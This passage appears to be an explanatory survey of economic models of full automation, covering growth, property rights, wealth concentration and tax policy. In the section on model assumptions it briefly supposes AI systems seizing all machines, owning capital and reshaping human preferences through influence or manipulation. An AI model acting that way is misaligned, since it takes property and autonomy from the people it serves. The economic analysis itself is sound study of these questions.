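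When all the conditions hold, the representative household describes total output exactly, because many owners who share the same r, ρ and η add up to a single large owner with the same growth rate. When the conditions fail, growth can depend on who owns the capital, for instance because a more patient group comes to hold more of it.

### What the models assume about power

In the derivation, wealth kᵢ belongs to owner i forever. Kulveit's February 2026 essay argues that economists carry assumptions like this over from the human economy without noticing. Enforcing property rights requires a state that has a monopoly on violence, can monitor what people do and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. He cites colonial and totalitarian regimes as purely human cases in which property depended on power. A model with secure property rights therefore includes an assumption about government.

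Kulveit also objects to the assumption that all consumers are human. Economists treat a firm's profit as a means to an end, because it eventually reaches people who spend it on things they want. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should arguably count as consumption too. In the table above, the AI system consumes nine times as much as the person, and the economy's total consumption would include all of it.

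Kulveit's less familiar objection concerns preferences, which models usually take as given and fairly stable. He compares people living among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with her parents. The parents can change what she wants by force or manipulation, but often they only need to point out consequences or show her something new. She probably shares their religion too. Children get some legal protection from this kind of influence, and adults might come to need something similar. An economist who accepted that could no longer assume that people are the best judges of their own interests.

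The distinction between capital and labor may not hold either. The distinction depends on people being able to own capital but not labor, and slavery already blurred it. AI systems can be reproduced like machines, but they also learn and make decisions like workers, and they might belong to people or to themselves. Models of competition usually assume a definite number of competitors, but AI systems are hard to count because they can be copied, split or merged. An economist who works on AI and growth replied that he had dropped the division between capital and labor in his own work. He added that papers with unfamiliar setups are much harder to publish in journals than papers that make small changes to standard models.

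### Which conclusions survive

One commenter on the essay agreed that economists can easily build models that are both rigorous and misguided, but asked for clear examples of conclusions that fail. The commenter argued that predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share still hold when some consumers are AI systems or when AI influences what people want.

For output, this is largely correct. If an AI system seized every machine tomorrow and went on reinvesting 56% of output, the economy in Korinek and Suh's model would still grow 18% a year. Continuing insecurity of ownership would harm growth more than a single seizure. Suppose raiders took 10% of every owner's machines each year and consumed what they took. The return to owners would fall from 40% to 30%, which would cut growth from 18% to 13%.

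The prediction about labor's share also holds, but it has to refer to human labor. If AI systems owned themselves and received pay, statisticians might record that pay as labor income, and labor's share could approach 100% while people earned almost nothing. As the previous section explained, a lasting taste for human-made goods could keep human labor's share up. But AI buyers might have no interest in human singers, which would make a share near zero more likely. AI influence over human tastes could raise or lower that share, depending on what the AI systems, or whoever directs them, wanted people to buy.

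Kulveit's objections do much more to weaken conclusions about who ends up rich. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz breaks this argument down into eight premises. The four he marks as implicit are that the universe continues to support human life, that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when machines are far smarter than they are, and that governments or others respect property claims of any size indefinitely. He accepts that the conclusion follows from all eight, which he calls basic math, but he disputes the premises.

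Some people argue that human property can stay secure, whereas the growth models assume that it does. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights of their own. He argues that they would come to rely on the property system and would then avoid stealing from people or killing them, because doing so would undermine it. On this view, the safety of human property depends on how people set up their institutions.

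Conclusions about human welfare also depend on assumptions about the household's preferences and consumption. Korinek and Suh's model measures the household's welfare by its own fixed preferences, so when its consumption grows 18% a year, it is better off by definition. If AI systems had shaped those preferences to suit themselves, rising consumption would be weaker evidence that people's lives were improving. If the household's consumption included spending by AI systems, its growth might not be evidence about people's lives.

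Kulveit replied to the commenter that he hadn't wanted to dissect individual papers, and he didn't name a growth result that fails. He pointed to a critique that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of Trammell and Patel's essay, and endorsed six of its points. He put the chance that the essay's central assumptions would hold at roughly one in a hundred. He also named Anton Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids these mistakes, even though *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* has a single household that owns everything. This choice fits his acceptance of narrow models that are clearly labeled.

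His essay uses a calculation to show how quickly unstated assumptions can weaken a conclusion. If an analysis depends on ten of them and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. This treats the assumptions as independent. Some are probably correlated, since a state that people still control is also more likely to protect their property, which would raise the combined odds. Kulveit warns that others may conflict, which would lower them. The calculation also applies only to a conclusion that needs all ten assumptions. An AK growth rate needs far fewer of them than a forecast about whose descendants will own most of the world's wealth.

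Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if AI brings about capital-driven growth and the economist Thomas Piketty's account of inequality then applies. Read this way, their essay makes a conditional claim, and the chance that people will lose their property doesn't refute it. But they also advise readers who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth to start accumulating capital as early as possible, get into private AI firms and take unusually large risks. An investor who follows this advice is betting that her claims will still be enforceable after full automation, and the model provides no way to estimate the odds of that.

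## How wealth spreads or concentrates when households differ

As full automation shrinks wages, income inequality moves toward wealth inequality. If every owner saved at the same rate and earned the same return, each person's share of capital would stay where it started. But people differ in both respects, and those differences compound over time, which can make wealth more unequal.

### From unequal pay to unequal wealth

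Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They originally used 0.83 for wealth, and lowered it after the report they had relied on went offline.) A simple formula links the two figures. Suppose people rank in the same order by wages as by wealth, and every unit of wealth earns the same return. Then:

**income Gini = labor share × wage Gini + capital share × wealth Gini**

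With a capital share of 40%, a wage Gini of 0.20 gives the actual income Gini of 0.42. Actual wages are more unequal than that. The gap arises partly because the highest earners and the largest owners aren't always the same people, so the formula is only a rough guide. If the capital share rose to 70%, the income Gini would be 0.59. If all income went to capital, it would be 0.75, well above the highest national figure on record.

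Even 0.75 may be too low, because rich and poor people own different kinds of capital. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Most houses don't sit on much valuable land either. Trammell and Patel calculate that the $411,000 price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

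They expect company stocks to gain far more, and stock ownership is much more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stocks that households hold, and the next 9% own 39%. The bottom half own 1%, and 42% of Americans own no stocks. Even if each of these groups divided its stocks equally among its members, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. Private startups have even fewer owners.

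This first step has had a modest effect so far. The US labor share fell by roughly ten percentage points between 1987 and 2019, and in the formula a rise of that size in the capital share adds about 0.055 to the income Gini. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) also finds that moving income from labor to capital, with ownership unchanged, explains only a small part of the rise in US inequality, and attributes more of it to changes in who owns the capital.

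### How small differences compound

Suppose capital earns 25% a year after depreciation. One owner reinvests 80% of her capital income and another reinvests 60%, so their fortunes grow 20% and 15% a year. Both start with one unit:

| Years | Fortune growing 20% a year | Fortune growing 15% a year | Faster saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1,084 | 89% |
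| 100 | 83 million | 1.2 million | 99% |

The slower saver becomes very rich but still ends up with about 1% of the total. The ratio between the two fortunes doubles every 16 years. If capital earned 5% instead of 25%, the same saving habits would make the fortunes grow by 4% and 3% a year, and the ratio would take 72 years to double. So very high returns can speed up divergence even if nobody's behavior changes.

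Compounding can favor people who start out poorer. If the faster-growing fortune began at a tenth the size of the other, it would catch up after 54 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to pull ahead because they have historically saved a larger share of their income and earned higher returns. But their argument depends only on some people continuing to save more than others. After enough time, those people will be among the richest, whatever they started with.

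### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Thomas Piketty argued similarly in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow through the generations until something like a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when workers are scarce, accumulating capital makes it less valuable.

Return to the economy of ten workers and twenty machines, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. One woman owns half the machines and other people own the rest. She then saves enough to add ten more:

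| Yearly income | At the start | After she adds ten machines | If the return and the wage had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her machines | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Other owners' machines | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Workers | 60 | 80 | 60 |

In the middle column, her extra machines lower the return on all machines. She gains about 4 and the other owners lose about 8, while workers gain about 20. If all the owners tried to get richer this way, they would collectively get poorer. In the last column, full automation lets machines run without workers, so adding more of them no longer lowers the return. Her investment doubles her income and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

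The evidence that labor and capital have complemented each other is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Capital's share of income has also tended to be lower in countries with more capital per worker. And growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for centuries, whereas each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently if labor hadn't been a bottleneck.

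Piketty's case for easy substitution relied on Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both the capital stock and the capital share were unusually low. Trammell and Patel suggest other explanations, including heavy regulation of capital at the time.

### How far the capital share would rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make it much easier to replace workers with machines, and finds it plausible that the capital share would then rise as capital accumulated. But he argues that a rise to 70% or 80% requires much weaker conditions than a rise to 100%. For the labor share to reach zero, he says, either capital and labor must be perfect substitutes or capital must accumulate without limit.

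Capital can accumulate without limit only if one more machine is always worth buying, no matter how many already exist. That machine's yearly return has to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware makes it obsolete. If savers also want 3% for waiting, capital has to earn 33% a year forever. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers therefore also makes them more expensive to own.

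Suppose the elasticity is 2, and the return on one more machine falls towards 25% as machines accumulate. Owners stop adding machines when the return reaches 33%, and the capital share settles at 25/33, or about 76%. Labor keeps almost a quarter of income, but the rough formula for the Gini coefficient still gives 0.62, about the same as South Africa's record. Albrecht's objection rules out the extreme outcome in this case, but most of the shift from wage inequality to wealth inequality still happens.

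Capital can also keep accumulating despite his 33% hurdle. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, raising yearly depreciation from 10% to 30% cuts growth from 18% to 8%, but capital still accumulates without limit. Cheaper replacements also partly offset the losses from obsolescence. If machines get 25% cheaper each year, an owner's old machines lose value, but the same saving buys a third more new ones than the year before.

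Albrecht calls a labor share of zero a "knife-edge" case because it requires an infinite elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which looks like an arbitrary assumption. The assumption is less arbitrary in a task model, where full automation makes capital and labor perfect substitutes. Labor also need not become worthless, contrary to what Albrecht says, because the wage can stay constant while labor's share falls toward zero.

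His point about diminishing returns is harder to answer. If production needs land, energy or minerals that machines can't replace, the return on machines could eventually fall below any minimum that investors require. Capital would then stop accumulating, though the owners of those resources might receive much of the income that labor lost.

### Who earns the higher returns

Investors earn different returns partly because some investments have fixed costs. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel expect private companies to become more important for the same reason. Small new firms that take customers from older ones account for a substantial part of economic growth. While these firms are private, their gains go mostly to founders,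 early employees and large investors.

Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which small investors can't easily value. They also argue that extreme inequality would give firms less reason to list their shares, because ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

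Startups now also create new fortunes that displace old ones. If AI systems replace human founders, the owners of those systems will receive the founders' gains, and this source of turnover will disappear. But AI might also make private firms easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool. Public companies can already own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. As private ownership grows, fewer people have access to these investments, but that alone doesn't show how much more those who have it earn.

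Differences in returns between households must last to cause a spiral of wealth concentration. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) sets the typical spread of returns at about five percentage points, based on research on actual households, but a household's advantage in the simulation shrinks by about 8% a year on average. An investor who starts with a five-point advantage would end up less than twice as rich as an otherwise identical one. If the advantage were permanent, she would be about 70 times as rich after a century. With fading advantages and some turnover between generations, the simulated wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 without taxes.

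Households could differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 80% or lose 50% each year. Its average return is 15%, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 into 90. An owner who keeps half her wealth in cash, and restores that balance every year, turns 100 into 105 over the same two years. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves equally and has access to the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

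### Heirs, trusts and poor countries

Most people today acquire wealth by saving part of their wages, and their savings help raise the wages of younger workers. Without wages, a young person's wealth would depend on how much her parents had and how much of it they passed on. Education and family connections would matter much less. If someone squandered an inheritance, she and her children would have almost no way to earn it back.

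Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending too quickly. AI systems might enforce such commitments better than human trustees. Charitable foundations could also grow enormously. American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 40% and spent 5% would still grow 35% a year. Longer lives would delay inheritance, so people might be poor for most of their lives and extremely rich at the end.

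Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country gains little from having a large workforce. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have roughly a tenth of the other's income per person, however fast both grew.

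Natural resources are a partial exception, as the data centers in the oil-rich Gulf states show. But resource owners receive only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all natural resources, their share of world income would probably not rise much above 5% for a long time. Foreigners already own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Wossnig's simulation suggests that rich countries could fall behind too. In one version, a country like Britain pays foreign owners about an eighth of its output each year to use their AI. The owners reinvest part of this money, and foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. If the payments grow to a quarter or half of output, foreigners eventually own nearly all the capital. These results depend on the assumed payments, but they show that a country can automate successfully while its residents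 lose ownership of its capital.

### When automation raises the return on wealth

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on some owners earning or saving more than others. Moll and colleagues show how automation could concentrate wealth even if everyone earned the same return. In their basic model, each household has a probability p each year of losing its whole fortune, for example through a reckless heir. In the long run, the return on wealth r is above households' discount rate ρ (which here includes the risk of losing the fortune):

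**r − ρ = p × η × net capital share**

Between losses, a fortune grows at (r − ρ)/η, which equals p times the net capital share (capital's share of income after depreciation). As in Korinek and Suh's model, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If fortunes last 25 years on average, p is 4%, so surviving fortunes grow 0.8% a year when the net capital share is 20% and 1.6% a year when it is 40%.

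Many standard growth models assume that savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, and Albrecht uses this assumption as his benchmark. If automation raises the return above that level, people save more until it falls back. In Moll and colleagues' model, households keep losing their fortunes, so maintaining a larger capital stock requires a permanently higher return. Owners therefore keep some of the gains that would otherwise have gone to workers, and wages can stagnate or fall.

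The model also predicts how income is spread among the rich. Economists often describe this with a number, here called tail inequality, which is higher when incomes rise more steeply towards the top. At 0.5, entering the top 0.1% takes about three times as much income as entering the top 1%. In the basic model, tail inequality equals the net capital share, which is about 0.2 in the United States. Actual US tail inequality is about 0.7, so the basic model misses most of the inequality at the top.

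A more detailed version with risky investments comes closer. The automation of routine jobs since 1980 raises its measure of tail inequality from 0.54 to 0.65, which means that the threshold for the top 0.1% rises from about 3.5 to 4.5 times the threshold for the top 1%. That is about three quarters of the increase that Piketty and two co-authors estimated. It is probably near the upper end of what automation could explain, because the calculation attributes the entire fall in the labor share to automation, which is only one of several possible causes.

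Some direct evidence also supports the mechanism. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, and that the gap between that return and the one at which fortunes would grow in line with the economy has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Interest rates on safe government debt fell over the same period, but the rich hold much of their wealth in businesses and stocks, and cheaper borrowing raises returns for investors who use debt.

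The frequency of losses doesn't appear in the basic model's formula for tail inequality. When fortunes last longer, capital builds up and its return falls, which cancels the effect on inequality. Under full automation the return needn't fall, so longer-lasting fortunes would grow larger. Trusts therefore matter more, as does Trammell and Patel's suggestion that AI might make the world more stable, with fewer of the shocks that used to break up fortunes.

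### When workers save less

Falling wages can also reduce the total amount of capital. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) model an economy in which smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they invest less in machines and in their own training. The next generation starts with less of both and earns even less.

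Suppose young workers earn 100 and save 20. If machines cut their pay to 70 and they save the same fraction, the next generation inherits 14 instead of 20. The decline eventually stops, but every generation may be worse off than the one before. A model with a single household that lives forever can't produce this result, because a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and lead the household to save more. Sachs and Kotlikoff find that transfers between generations could make everyone better off.

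Lower saving is one way this can happen, and *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models another. In the model, junior jobs prepare people for more productive work later. Automating these jobs delays much of the pay in careers that depend on experience. Fewer people then choose those careers, so the economy has fewer experienced workers. If the machines save firms only a little money, long-run output falls. Policy can help less here than in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, because the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

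If automation needs workers' savings to fund investment, it could slow itself down by cutting their wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation stops needing those savings. They separate AI that does human work, which they call artificial labor, from other capital. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income earned by artificial labor and other capital cover the investment needed to maintain the machines and continue automating.

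In the following example, people save half of any income from capital or artificial labor and a tenth of any wages:

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 95 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 38 |
| Income from artificial labor | 10 | 20 |
| Wages | 50 | 37 |
| Savings from capital and artificial labor | 25 | 29 |
| Investment needed | 27 | 28 |

Automation at first needs 2 units of workers' savings and afterwards needs none, even though output has fallen and people still do much of the work. Edhan and Hellman prove that this is possible because automation shifts income towards sources that finance more automation. But they take the required pace of automation as given, so they don't explain why competing firms would adopt machines that reduce output.

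Workers can still own capital after breakaway. Edhan and Hellman classify savings by the source of the income, so a nurse's dividends count as capital income. If workers had bought many shares before breakaway, they would benefit from it as owners. If they hadn't, automation could continue even if they couldn't afford to save.

Total wages can also shrink while the remaining workers are paid well. Most jobs combine several tasks, and a job still needs a person if even one of its essential tasks does. As automation nears completion, total wages and the number of jobs fall in about the same proportion, so average pay in the remaining jobs can stay the same or rise. People without much capital would then split into a small group with good wages and a large group with none.

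### The speed of automation

Workers can become owners if they have enough time to save. In a 2026 draft, the finance economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens study what happens if workers are worse at holding capital than its existing owners. Suppose owners' wealth grows 5% a year, while a worker's savings grow only 3% on their own. If she has 100, she must add 2 from her wages this year to keep up, and the amount she adds must grow 5% each year after that. If automation keeps her wages too low to cover these additions, she falls behind.

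Bond and Kremens distinguish three regimes by the speed of automation, and capital comes to dominate only if automation is fast enough. They also find that the same technology can lead to two different long-run outcomes (steady states). Which one the economy reaches depends on where it starts, and it can be trapped in the worse one. A temporary loss of workers' wealth could therefore have permanent effects.

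When the model is calibrated to the United States, current automation is too slow for capital to dominate. The pace of automation comes from a 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, or slightly less than 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the earlier example based on Aghion and colleagues' task model, the capital share kept rising only if that rate was above 2%.

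Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. He started from a 2023 assessment that language models could help with about 20% of tasks. He then assumed, based on a study of computer vision, that AI could profitably do only 23% of those tasks within ten years. AI has become far more capable since then. If it took over all of that 20% within ten years, the remaining tasks would shrink by about 2.2% a year, just above the 2% threshold. So a moderate error in the forecast could change the conclusion, though Bond and Kremens's threshold may differ from the one in Aghion and colleagues' model.

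Recent evidence doesn't establish how fast AI is displacing workers. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools let it operate with fewer workers, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). But a company can have several reasons for layoffs, and Wossnig describes the evidence on whether AI is displacing workers across the economy as mixed.

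Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses US data on AI adoption, investment, wages and stock ownership to place the economy near the boundary between a scenario in which automation raises long-run capital and consumption and one in which it lowers both. The scenarios also differ in how widely people own the gains from automation, so the pace of automation alone doesn't determine the outcome.

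Greater AI capability also doesn't translate directly into automation. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) treats automation as one of five kinds of technological change, which also include tools that make workers more productive. Wages could keep growing and give workers more time to buy capital if firms use AI mainly as such a tool. But if firms use it mainly to replace people, Acemoglu's 2024 forecast will be a poor guide to how much time workers have.

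## What taxes and transfers can do when capital earns almost everything

People who own no capital when their wages collapse could live on transfers, and fast growth would eventually let a small share of output fund them. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year and the country has about 340 million residents, so 1% of output shared equally comes to roughly $880 a person. Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply that amount almost 14-fold if the population stayed the same, to about $12,000 a person in today's money, or nearly $49,000 for a family of four. The official poverty line for such a family is now about $33,000.

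A fixed payment takes up a smaller share of output as the economy grows. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses as its benchmark a basic income that costs 11% of output, or about $9,700 per person today. After ten years of 30% annual growth, the same payment would cost 0.8% of output.

None of this changes anyone's relative position. Someone who lives on the 1% transfer receives 1% of the average income today and 1% in ten years. She can buy far more food, medicine and other machine-made goods, but she still owns nothing. She is also no closer to buying a beach house, because its price rises with the wealth of the people bidding for it.

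### How long growth takes to pay for lost wages

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates the transfer needed to keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. In that baseline, output grows 2% a year and labor receives 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 10% but cuts labor's share to 22.9%, a transfer of 5.3% of output makes up the difference after ten years. By the same method, 5.3% would also be enough if growth were 30% and wages had disappeared.

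The early years are much harder. If wages vanished at the start of that 30% boom, replacing them would take 47% of output after one year, 29% after three and 18% after five. Growth might also be slower, and at 5% a year, replacing all wages would still take 45% of output after ten years. These figures are totals, so they don't guarantee that any particular worker would be fully compensated.

Governments would have to raise this money while their main source of revenue shrank. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on work can bring in:

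**maximum labor tax revenue / output = labor share / (1 + ε × labor share)**

Here ε measures how much people cut back on work when it pays less. US taxes total about 25% of output. If ε is 0.5, a labor tax could raise that much only while the labor share stayed above about 29%, and the tax rate at that share would be close to 88%. With a labor share of 10%, the tax could raise at most 9.5% of output.

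### Flat taxes on consumption and on capital income

Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption rather than capital income. A constant consumption tax raises prices by the same proportion every year, so nobody gains by spending sooner. It works like a one-time levy on the wealth people start with. A tax on capital income reduces the return on saving, so people save less, which permanently slows growth in a capital-driven economy.

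The difference is large in the fully automated economy from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where capital earns 40% a year after depreciation and output grows 18%. Suppose people own 100 units of capital on average, everyone has the same preferences and nobody earns wages. The government taxes either capital income or consumption at a flat rate and shares the revenue equally. These two rates give a person with no capital the same consumption at the start:

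| | No tax | 25% tax on capital income | 83% tax on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 18% | 13% | 18% |
| Consumption of a person with no capital | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same person after ten years | 0 | 34 | 52 |
| Consumption of a person with 100 units | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Consumption of a person with 10,000 units | 2,200 | 1,710 | 1,210 |

The average owner consumes more at first under the capital income tax than under the consumption tax, because she saves less, but after ten years she consumes less.

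Neither tax changes anyone's share of total capital. People who expect their payments to keep growing have no reason to save any of them, so a person who owned no capital still owns none. A flat consumption tax can therefore make living standards much more equal without changing the distribution of wealth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that as the tax rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption approaches the average, with no loss of growth.

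Real governments couldn't go that far. At very high rates, people would evade the tax, trade on black markets or make more things at home. If this limits the consumption tax rate, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Consumption would also be a smaller share of output than it is now. They estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could fund today's US government, because Americans consume about two thirds of national income. In the economy above, people consume only 44% of output, so raising the same share of output would take a rate of about 57%.

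Growiec and colleagues recommend a basic income funded by taxes on capital, or giving everyone capital directly. They expect physical capital such as chips and robots to become the economy's bottleneck and earn nearly all income, so policies that don't target it would miss most of the inequality. But they deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework, so it can't show how much a capital tax would reduce growth. They also focus on inequality in income and ownership, which can persist even if a consumption tax equalizes living standards.

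### Taxes that change who owns capital

A tax shrinks large fortunes relative to small ones only if it takes a larger fraction of the large ones. Suppose the 25% capital income tax applied only to the very rich. Their fortunes would grow 13% a year, while other people's would grow 18%. A taxed fortune that started out 100 times as large as an untaxed one would be 65 times as large after ten years and about 11 times as large after fifty. Total growth would be lower, especially at first, when the rich own most of the capital.

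If large investors earn higher returns, moving capital from them to small investors would also slow growth by lowering the economy's average return. Trammell and Patel accept both reductions in growth to limit inequality. The second would be smaller if banks or funds could pool small savings and invest them as profitably as large fortunes. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, which amounts to a 100% tax on any saving above the limit.

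A wealth tax is meant to offset differences in returns, which may affect inequality more than people's efforts to avoid the tax do. This was the result in Wossnig's simulation, but its estimate of the effect of avoidance is imprecise.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than yearly taxes on the living. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. They propose taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting from a payment to every newborn.

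But such a tax works slowly. In an economy growing 18% a year, a fortune grows about 143-fold over a 30-year generation. If the state took half of it, the heirs would regain the pre-tax amount in about four years, although their fortune would stay half as large relative to untaxed ones.

### Land and other fixed resources

A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't avoid it by moving the land abroad. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare minerals and unique datasets. It also applies to monopoly profits, if the government can tell them apart from the ordinary return investors need.

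A tax on natural resources can raise only as much as the resources earn, because nobody would want to own them if the tax took more. Natural resources receive about 5% of world income. If 5% of US output were shared equally, each person would get about $4,400 now and $61,000 after ten years of 30% growth. Payments of this size could end poverty, but they would barely affect inequality. If the income Gini coefficient were 0.95 and resources were owned in proportion to other wealth, taxing away all resource income and sharing it equally would lower the coefficient to about 0.90.

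Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though it may stay low for a long time before then. If the share rose that high, a resource tax could raise far more revenue without slowing growth.

### Owning shares instead of receiving payments

A government could also buy shares in companies through a public investment fund, or give every resident shares, an arrangement called universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood see both as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI replaced workers, which is also when labor taxes would bring in least. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will earn little, but people will still have their wages.

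In the 18% economy, a public fund that owned a tenth of all capital could pay out 4.4% of output every year and still keep its tenth. Once the fund owned the shares, it wouldn't need any further taxes, so private owners would have as much reason to invest as before. But acquiring the shares would slow growth. Seizing them could make investors fear another seizure, and buying them would take money that the government has to raise.

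Giving shares to individuals spreads ownership itself, but people could sell their shares, and without wages they would struggle to buy them back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a limit on how fast people may spend their wealth might also be needed, much as workers today can't withdraw their Social Security early. State ownership of all capital would avoid this problem and capture any advantages of large-scale investing, but everyone would then depend on the state for income.

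Public ownership doesn't remove the need for adequate taxes. In Wossnig's simulation, a government's solvency depends on whether it taxes enough, not on whether households, foreigners or the state own the capital. Governments that tax enough build a public share fund from their surpluses. If governments promise a universal income without enough revenue, their debt grows faster than the economy.

Even very fast growth wouldn't solve that problem. If lenders in the economy growing 18% a year demanded the 40% annual return that capital earns, a government debt worth 1% of output would grow to about 30% of output in 20 years without any payments.

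Here is how the main options compare in a capital-driven economy:

| Policy | Growth | Income inequality | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat consumption tax with equal transfers | Unchanged in the simplest case | Falls after transfers, but not before them | Unchanged, or still rising if some owners save or earn more |
| Progressive capital tax | Slower | Falls | Falls |
| Inheritance tax | Slower, but probably by less | Falls with each generation | Falls with each generation |
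| Land and resource taxes | Unchanged | Falls slightly while the resource share is low | Falls slightly as land loses value |
| Public or universal share ownership | Depends on how the state acquires the shares | Falls | Falls, if people keep their shares |

### Capital that moves abroad

A tax on machines gives their owners a reason to build the next ones elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other.

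Suppose an investor has 100 units of capital in each of two countries and reinvests all her returns in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, she has 10 units to invest after the first year, which brings the low-tax country to 110 units while the other stays at 100. The low-tax country takes about eight years to reach twice the other's capital. If capital earns 100% a year, she has 200 units to invest after the first year, which brings the low-tax country to 300 units. It reaches twice the other's capital after about seven months.

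The example assumes that old machines keep their value. If they lose 30% of their value a year, as some AI chips do, and their owner replaces them only in the low-tax country, capital can leave the high-tax country quickly even at a 5% return. After one year, the high-tax country has 70 units and the low-tax country has 140.

Full automation would also make it easier for capital to move, because a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space. Today a tax haven's small population keeps its economy small, so larger countries lose little by threatening it. In 2010, the United States pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. A haven full of robot factories might be harder to threaten. If it started with 1% of the world's capital and attracted all new investment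 while the world economy grew 18% a year, it would hold more than half of the world's capital after about four years.

Consumption taxes are harder to avoid by moving capital abroad, because a country can tax what its residents buy even if their income comes from factories elsewhere. Residents would have to move away themselves to avoid the tax, and people care much more about where they live than about where their machines are.

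### Whether a global capital tax is the only remedy

Trammell and Patel originally argued that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that people could escape even a global tax by saving less. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, the return before tax has to rise, which happens only when there is less capital. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

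In the earlier example of ten workers and twenty machines, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each machine earns 2. If owners won't accept less than that after tax, a 20% tax means each machine must earn 2.5 before tax, so the number of machines falls to about 16.5. Total wages drop from 60 to 51 and the tax raises 8, so workers end up with 59 even if they receive all the revenue. With an elasticity of 2, half the machines disappear and workers end up with 58. Easier substitution makes the tax worse for workers, as Albrecht says.

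His argument applies while workers still need machines to be productive, which could be the case for decades. After full automation, in the simplest model, a capital tax would still slow growth but would no longer lower wages, and people without capital would gain from the transfers at first. Whether they gained in the long run would depend on how much the tax slowed growth.

Other economists objected that the government could tax consumption. Albrecht credits Basil Halperin with pointing out that consumption and land would remain taxable. Trammell and Patel thank Tom Holden for pressing a similar point. In a correction added to their essay in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax with equal transfers discourages neither spending nor saving in an AK economy. They now specify that redistributing capital is the only way to limit inequality in wealth and in pre-tax income.

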